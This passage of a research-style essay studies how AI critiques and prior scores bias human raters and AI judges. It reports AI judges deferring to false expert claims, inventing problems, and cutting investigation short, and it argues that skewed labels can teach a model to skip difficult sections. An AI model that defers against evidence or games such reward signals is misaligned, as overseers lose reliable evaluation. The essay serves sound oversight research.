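| Fort and Sagot, good program | 0.947 → 0.983 | 98.4% → 98.2% and 94.1% → 97.1% |
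| Fort and Sagot, poor program | 0.947 → 0.944 | 98.1% → 95.8% and 94.6% → 95.2% |
| Berzak and colleagues | No comparison | Lower, by roughly 1 to 2 points with Turbo |
| Schroeder and colleagues | All five chose GPT-4's theme: 8% → 28–38% | No objective standard |

Agreement rose in three of the four rows that report it. Accuracy rose clearly in one of those three, rose for only one of two people in another, and could not be determined in the third. So high agreement between raters who saw the same critique is weak evidence that their ratings are right.

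### AI judges that see an earlier score

Developers also use AI models as judges, which are cheap to run and not subject to boredom. But an AI judge often receives an earlier score along with the text, for example when a system has a rejected draft revised and judged again.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 20 short texts, such as summaries and code reviews. Each model scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision, although it was unchanged, and gave an attempt number and an earlier score that the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

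| Judge | Change in mean score | Cohen's *d* | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

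Only the score change for Llama 3.1 8B was clearly compatible with zero. Scores for code reviews moved least. Collins's objection to the human experiments also applies here, because nothing in the judges' input indicated that the earlier score was random. Still, the results show that the second judgement wasn't independent of the first, which matters to anyone who counts them as two opinions.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score, but the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The anchoring index, which compares a high verdict with a low one, would be close to zero here despite the large effect. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to being told that someone had rejected the text, or to the attempt number, which appeared only alongside the earlier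 score.

The researchers tried two remedies with GPT-4.1 on a single summary, where seeing an earlier score had lowered the model's average score by 0.43 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. Telling it to disregard earlier scores left the drop at 0.46, although the model no longer scored the summary lower after seeing a 1.0 than after seeing a 3.9. Measuring only the anchoring index would therefore have missed the remaining drop.

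The warning did better on real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. On 219 messages with a known correct label, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% without seeing the earlier label and 11% when it saw it. The warning helped less on these messages, raising the rates to 30% without the earlier label and 23% with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out the earlier score wherever the system allows it.

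### AI judges that can check the evidence

An AI judge with tools can run code, query databases and open files, so it ought to be harder to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this on about 980 tasks that AI agents had attempted, such as fixing software or moving records between databases. Automatic checks determined whether each attempt had succeeded. Each judge assessed each attempt three times, and the researchers took the majority decision. They then repeated this, adding only the claim that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

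| Judge | Accuracy without the claim | When only false claims appear | When claims always oppose the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% | 62.8% |

The last column includes cases where the claim corrected a judge's mistake. Taking a majority of three runs didn't protect the judges, because every run contained the same claim. False claims did the most damage to the most accurate judge. On four of the five sets of tasks, judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. A fault-finding critic would push them the same way.

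Brown and colleagues had three AI models classify how the judges went wrong. When the two Claude judges erred, they usually investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert. One of them confirmed that all 200 customer records had been copied correctly and still gave the work a failing grade. This resembles score anchoring without attention narrowing.

The other two judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a problem. One example in the paper looks much like attention narrowing. An agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but instead made up a table of 12. When the judge saw no claim about the quality of the work, it discovered this and rated the work 25% complete. After reading a claim that the work met every requirement, it made 11 checks instead of 30, never looked at the real data and rated the work 95% complete.

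Wording changed the size of the effect. In a related test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a failed attempt contained. It marked far more of the errors named in a note when the note said the attempt contained them than when the note asked it to check for them. "Definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts across the four judges.

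### Remedies that also block good corrections

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the claim reversed | Wrong verdicts the claim corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line saying that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Instructions distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
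| Second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning prevented the most harm but also the most benefit. Across all four judges, about a third of the corrections, the ones a developer would want to keep, came from the judge running a check it had previously skipped.

Whether the warning helps depends on how often the claims are right. Suppose the judge alone is right 75% of the time, and claims are right with probability *c*, independently of the judge. A false claim contradicts a correct verdict in 0.75(1 − *c*) of cases, and a true claim contradicts a wrong verdict in 0.25*c*. With the rates in the table, the warning improves accuracy if *c* is below about 68% and reduces it if *c* is higher. If claims are right 90% of the time, they raise the judge's accuracy by about 5 points without the warning and by about 2 points with it. So a warning makes sense for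 a weak critic but removes much of the benefit of a good one. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of claim the judge would see, so it may work less well in practice.

### Panels of different AI models

The errors of AI models from different companies overlap a good deal, even when nobody shows them a critique, so a panel of models provides fewer independent opinions than it has members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agree. Giving more weight to the better judges doesn't make up the difference, because the judges' votes don't contain the missing information.

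Ignoring the overlap leads to overconfident conclusions. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent gave a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. A shared critique, which neither paper gave its judges, would probably raise the correlation further.

### What a model would learn from these labels

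If labels mainly record the flaws that a critic flags, a model trained on them should learn to avoid those flaws more than others. The harm comes from errors that differ between kinds of flaw, because these can change how answers rank. Lowering every score by a point would do little harm, since the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose a factual error and a missing section each deserve a 2-point deduction. Unaided labelers find each one 40% of the time, so the average deduction is 0.8 points for both. When labelers see a critique that flags factual errors but never missing sections, they catch 90% of the factual errors and 20% of the missing sections. The average deduction rises to 1.8 points for a factual error and falls to 0.4 for a missing section.

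Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a difficult section wrong. Under unaided labels, it loses 0.4 points on average if it includes the section and 0.8 if it leaves it out, so it does better to include it. Under the assisted labels, it loses 0.9 points on average if it includes the section and 0.4 if it leaves it out, so training rewards skipping difficult sections. Some of this would happen even without attention narrowing. If labelers still found 40% of omissions, the model would lose 0.8 points by leaving the section out, which is slightly less than it would lose by including it. A critic that helps with only some kinds of flaw therefore changes the incentives by itself, and attention narrowing makes the change larger.

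Researchers have tested only the early steps of this argument:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Critics miss some kinds of flaw far more often than others | Tested, though which kinds they miss depends on the material |
| Evaluators find fewer of those flaws after reading a critique | Partly tested; clearest for prescribing and medical terms, imprecise for code |
| Extra evaluators don't make up the loss | Tested for suggested labels by Schroeder and colleagues, but not for unflagged flaws |
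| A reward model trained on the labels penalizes those flaws less | Untested |
| A model trained with that reward model produces more of them | Untested |

The fourth step would be much cheaper to test than the fifth. Researchers could collect assisted and unassisted ratings of the same answers, train a small reward model on each set, and have both models score pairs of answers that differ only in one planted flaw of a kind the critic usually misses. If the model trained on assisted ratings penalizes the flaw less than the other does, the distortion has passed from the labels into the training signal. A third reward model, trained on ratings from people who saw critiques covering every kind of flaw, would show whether a more complete critic prevents this.

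## Which ways of showing a critique keep the review broad?

Evaluators probably search most widely if they list the flaws they find before seeing the critique. The evidence is indirect, because researchers have tested this order on X-rays and quizzes rather than written critiques. People who commit to a judgement first can also be slow to use good advice afterwards. Leaving out the critic's verdict keeps it from swaying the score but does little to broaden the search. Most of the other remedies are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether they help evaluators find flaws the critique doesn't mention.

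### Judging before the critique appears

In a judge-first review, the evaluator reads the output, lists its flaws and gives a provisional score before the critique appears. They can then add flaws and revise the score. This should limit how much the critique narrows their attention and anchors their score, since they first search and score without it. Tufano and colleagues recommended this order for code review but didn't test it.

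*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. The study showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and explained its choice, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some workers saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing conditions, workers had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

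| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: worker chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: worker chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| All questions: worker chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested the next one on the plate. Workers therefore had to notice something the AI had missed, much as an evaluator has to notice an unflagged flaw. Their success rate fell from 49% to 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. The effect on a real review is probably smaller, because workers could choose only one ingredient and accepting the AI's choice meant missing the right one, whereas an evaluator can accept a comment and keep looking.

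Forcing didn't improve accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, workers chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This drop offset the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. The three kinds of forcing gave statistically similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether it matters when experts see an AI's results. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight had to record their own diagnosis first. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above.

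Radiologists who saw the AI first reported 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Findings that fell just short of being flagged, with AI confidence of 55% to 59%, are better evidence of whether attention narrowed. The AI-first group reported 20% of these and the judge-first group 25%. The judge-first group hardly changed its answers after seeing the AI, so its results are close to those of people working alone. Narrowed attention would produce a gap like this, but the gap has a standard error of about 5 points and could be due to chance, and some of these findings were not actually present.

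The AI-first group missed 16% of real findings and the judge-first group missed 17%, counting a finding as real if most of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier agreed on it. Judging first made the radiologists more independent of the AI but did not make their reviews more complete.

Judging first didn't noticeably slow people down either. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the judge-first group called the AI helpful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the AI-first group.

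The blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes another drawback of grading alone. Without support, grading a long answer against a complicated rubric is slow, and two people may interpret the rubric differently or overlook different things. When the goal is a list of flaws, overlooking different things is partly an advantage, because a project can combine the graders' lists.

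### When people stick to their first answer

The eight radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's results changed 70 of their 10,560 decisions afterwards, which was about 5% of the decisions on which they and the AI disagreed. Changing so few probably made them less accurate, because the published figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

They had little reason to change their minds, though, because the AI gave them a flag and a confidence level but no argument. A critique that quotes a faulty line gives the evaluator something to check. In the peer-review experiment with the frozen graph, reviewers revised their scores when new facts contradicted what they had first seen. Evaluators may therefore be more willing to revise a first judgement when the comments are specific.

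A project can also lock evaluators' first list of flaws and then ask them to accept or reject each of the critic's comments separately. Accepting a new flaw then only adds to their list, so they don't have to reverse themselves. The critique also can't make them forget their earlier doubts, because those are already written down. The main worry about this order is that people who know a critique is coming may search less carefully the first time. Both benefits and this worry are based on reasoning, not on study results.

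### Critiques on request

Another option is to let evaluators decide when to ask the critic for help. A reviewer who asks late has already searched alone, so this could reduce narrowing. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten employees at WirelessCar, a company in Sweden, each reviewed two of its code changes. For one change, an AI assistant gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they started. For the other, it only answered their questions.

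The reviewers generally preferred the AI-led review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes and for small, low-risk ones. Some preferred to ask for help when they knew the code well or wanted full control. But the researchers observed and interviewed the reviewers without counting the flaws they found or missed, so the preference doesn't show how broadly they searched. It may even be misleading, because in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

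One WirelessCar reviewer worried about focusing on the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The reviewer proposed having the AI summarise what the code does, then looking for problems alone, and only then asking the AI whether there are any more. This would keep the overview that people valued for large changes but delay the list of flaws. It seems better than leaving the timing entirely to the reviewer, because someone in a hurry can ask for the critique immediately and lose the benefit of searching alone first.

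### Leaving out the verdict

To reduce score anchoring, a project can show the critic's comments and evidence without a score, label or summary judgement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

The best evidence comes from the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. Raters who saw only quoted evidence avoided the drop in accuracy that seeing a wrong AI verdict caused. They were also more accurate than unassisted raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right, whereas search results alone had no clear effect either way. The drawback is that raters who see only the quotes miss the benefit of seeing a correct verdict.

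If the verdict is removed, a list of five comments can still guide what evaluators look for. Evaluators may also guess the verdict from the number and tone of the comments.

If evaluators need the verdict, perhaps to learn how a project uses its scoring scale, it should come last. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people saw a number either before or after the background information for an estimate. Their estimates were closer to the number when it came first. However, the reported effect size (*d* = 0.52) doesn't match the paper's averages and standard deviations, which give about 0.79, so this result needs checking.

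### Searching what the critique left out

After dealing with the critic's comments, an evaluator could make a second pass, limited to the parts of the output and the kinds of flaw that no comment covered. Alternatively, the critic could state what it did not check. Both ideas aim to stop evaluators from checking only what the critic mentioned, but published experiments don't appear to have tested either one.

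The instructions for the second pass should name the kinds of flaw to look for. People who saw the shortened fault tree underestimated "all other problems" even when that category was listed, so an instruction to check for anything else may achieve little. A specific instruction such as "Check whether the answer covers all four countries in the request" is more likely to work. In the code review experiment by Spadini and colleagues, a comment about one null-input bug made developers far more likely to find the other one. The comment was an example rather than an instruction, but the result shows how much a reminder can help reviewers find flaws they usually forget to look for.

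A critic's own account of what it checked is a weak basis for this list. If the critic wrongly claims to have verified the sources, the evaluator may skip them. Measured catch rates would be safer, such as "in tests, this critic caught 8 of 10 wrong figures and none of 10 missing sections". Evaluators can't work out these rates from the critiques, and they need them to judge how likely a part is to be sound when the critic reports no problem with it.

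Evaluators who are told which AI outputs are unreliable may still not make full use of that information. When Rastogi and colleagues told workers which AI predictions were unreliable, the workers still did much worse than people without the AI on the cases the AI got wrong.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a method for catching omissions. Experts decide which pieces of information each answer should contain, and an AI then looks for them in the text. The experts have to spend time on each request, but they can do so before anyone reads a critique. The post doesn't measure whether evaluators then miss fewer flaws. It also cites research showing that people refine their criteria as they read outputs, so a list written in advance will have gaps and could itself narrow what evaluators check.

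### Asking the critic for more than one problem

When a critic reports more kinds of problems, the evaluator has fewer left to find alone. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the AI model DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 changes to programs written in Go. In one condition, DeepSeek-V3 reported only the most important problem, as human reviewers usually do in a single comment. In the other conditions, it listed every problem it could find.

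To score the comments, the researchers had a second model turn each one into a code edit. They counted a success if at least one edit exactly matched the change the developers eventually made.

| What the critic produced | Comments per change | Changes matched |
|---|---|---|
| The most important problem | 1.0 | 17.2% |
| A list of all problems | 3.1 | 21.8% |
| A list, after reading related code | 4.1 | 25.6% |
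| Both lists merged | 7.2 | 28.0% |
| Merged list, pruned to five at most | 3.1 | 27.9% |
| The human reviewer's own comment | 1.0 | 36.1% |

A longer list has more chances to match a change, but those extra chances also help the reader. The first comment on the merged list matched only 19.0% of the changes by itself, so much of the gain came from later comments. The model could evidently detect some problems that it left out when it had to choose one. A critic told to choose one problem will omit flaws it could have reported, so a missing comment is weaker evidence that a flaw is absent.

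No human read these lists, and the scoring doesn't show how many of the extra comments were wrong. In OpenAI's earlier test, labelers found more flaws with eight comments than with four, but a longer list might look complete and discourage people from looking for other flaws.

Suppose a broader critic flags 50% of serious flaws instead of 30%. If the evaluator accepts 90% of the flagged flaws and finds 20% of the rest, they catch 55% of all serious flaws instead of 41%. If the longer list makes them search less and find only 10% of the unflagged flaws, they still catch 50% overall. A broader critic can therefore improve the review even if the evaluator misses a larger share of the flaws that the critic doesn't flag.

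Pruning involves a similar trade-off. Sun and colleagues removed a comment if the second model made no edit in response, or made the same edit as for a higher-ranked comment. This cut the merged list by more than half and lost almost no matches. In a review of a written report, the same rule might delete a comment about a missing section, because the second model may lack the information to write that section and so make no edit.

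### Opposing critiques and different critics

Two critiques that argue opposite sides should mainly reduce score anchoring, because their verdicts conflict. Jain and colleagues tested such a debate. Compared with unassisted raters, those who read the debate did no worse when the AI's own verdict was wrong and no better when it was right, so debate seems to have avoided harm by having little effect. It may not broaden the evaluator's search either. If the defending side only answers the attacking side's points, the evaluator reads twice as much about the same few flaws.

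Showing people alternative answers doesn't reliably stop them from following the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of each question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show the same overreliance. In the later study by Shi and colleagues, dividing the task didn't protect people from overreliance when the AI had already filled in most of the parts. A critic might do less harm by giving evaluators questions, such as "does each figure in section 3 have a source?", than by answering them, though this too is an inference from other tasks.

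Several critics can flag more flaws than one, but the gain is smaller than their number suggests because their errors overlap. When three evaluators review each answer, the project could give each one a different critic's comments. Suppose only one of three critics flags a particular flaw, and evaluators catch flagged flaws 90% of the time and unflagged ones 20% of the time. If all three evaluators read the same critic, chosen at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one finds the flaw. If each reads a different critic, the chance is 94%. The project has to keep flaws that only one evaluator reports, because a majority vote would usually discard this one.

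### Extra steps can backfire

Several of these remedies give evaluators more work, and people may respond by reporting fewer errors. That happened in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 online workers checked an AI's readings of greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. Those who had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a reading let more errors through.

The overall harm was small because these workers also rejected fewer correct readings. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for workers' characteristics. But a missed error usually matters more than a false alarm in a review meant to find flaws, so the same change in behaviour would do more harm there.

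Critique forms often make it easier to accept the AI's comments than to add new ones. OpenAI's labelers could adopt one of the critic's comments with a click but had to type out any flaw they found themselves. A fairer form would let them highlight a passage, choose a category and explain the problem later. *Bias in the Loop* recommends having one group judge the AI's output and another write the corrections, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it. The researchers didn't test that arrangement.

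Two other measures had no clear effect in the experiment. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers didn't improve accuracy, and workers whose first three AI readings were all wrong weren't noticeably more alert afterwards than those whose first three were right. Better presentation also can't help much with flaws that the evaluator wouldn't recognise. Workers caught 82% of misread digits but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

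### Measuring the loss in use

None of these remedies is certain to work, so a project should measure how much critiques narrow what its own evaluators check. To do this, it needs outputs with planted flaws that the critic missed, and a randomly chosen group of evaluators who review the same outputs without the critique.

The project should plant each flaw first, then run the critic several times and keep a critique that doesn't mention the flaw. Deleting a comment from a critique would be easier, but the unmentioned flaw would then be of a kind the critic normally catches. The planted flaws should include omissions. The project also has to keep the outputs with planted flaws out of its training data.

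If unaided evaluators find 40% of such flaws, about 80 reviews in each group can reliably detect a fall to 20%. Detecting a fall to 30% would take about 350. The reviews should come from many evaluators, because a few careless people could otherwise distort the result. *Bias in the Loop* suggests spreading planted errors throughout a task, but its experiment had no group without AI labels, so it couldn't measure how the labels affected people's search.

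### A protocol for one labeling project

Suppose a developer wants a flaw list and a score from 1 to 10 for 1,000 long AI-written answers a week, to train a reward model. Each answer goes through these steps:

| Who and when | What they see | What they record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expert, before the answer exists | The request | What a good answer must contain | Reasoned |
| Evaluator, first search | The request, the answer and the expert's list | Flaws, by highlight and category, and a provisional score; both are then locked | Order tested on other tasks by Buçinca and colleagues and Fogliato and colleagues |
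| Same evaluator, next | All the critic's comments with quoted passages, but no verdict | Accept or reject each comment | Hidden verdict tested on fact-checking by Jain and colleagues; longer lists tested without readers by Sun and colleagues |
| Same evaluator, second search | The kinds of flaw this critic often misses | Further flaws and a final score | Reasoned |
| A different worker, afterwards | The flaws on the final list | Written explanations | Proposed in *Bias in the Loop*, untested |

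Nobody has tested the whole sequence, so the project also needs a comparison group. Each week it adds 40 answers with planted flaws that the critic missed. Two evaluators review each answer, one with the critique and one without. Both follow the same steps and have the same total time, and the evaluator without the critique knows from the start that there won't be one. Another 60 ordinary answers go without a critique, so evaluators can't infer from a missing critique that an answer has a planted flaw. Two experts who know about the planted flaws agree on a reference score for each of the 40 answers.

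One of the two numbers the managers then monitor is attention narrowing, which is the share of planted flaws found without the critique minus the share found with it. After four weeks there are 160 planted answers. If evaluators without the critique found 64 of the flaws and those with it found 40, narrowing is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.25. This figure also includes any effect of evaluators searching less carefully at first because they expect a critique later.

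The other number is the pull, which measures how far the critique moves evaluators' scores toward the critic's verdict. Evaluators never see the verdict, but the comments may still convey it. The project picks the planted answers so that the verdict is about 2 points too high on half of them and 2 points too low on the other half, a gap of 4 points. Suppose evaluators with the critique score the first half 0.3 points too high on average and the second half 0.5 points too low. Their gap is 0.8 points, which is 0.20 of the critic's. Evaluators without the critique may share some of the critic's mistakes, so the project subtracts the same figure for them. If that figure is 0.05, the pull is 0.15. With 160 answers and scoring errors of about 1 point, the margin of error is roughly 0.11 either way. False criticisms that evaluators accept also add to the pull, so the managers should check for those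 before they attribute it to anchoring.

If the pull is clearly above zero, the project could stop asking evaluators for a final score and calculate it from the verified flaws, using fixed deductions. If narrowing is clearly above zero, the right response depends on how often the critic flags each kind of flaw. If narrowing is 0.15 and evaluators accept 90% of correct comments, the critique helps them catch a kind of flaw only if the critic flags it more than about 23% of the time. A separate evaluator should search for the kinds below that rate without seeing the critique.
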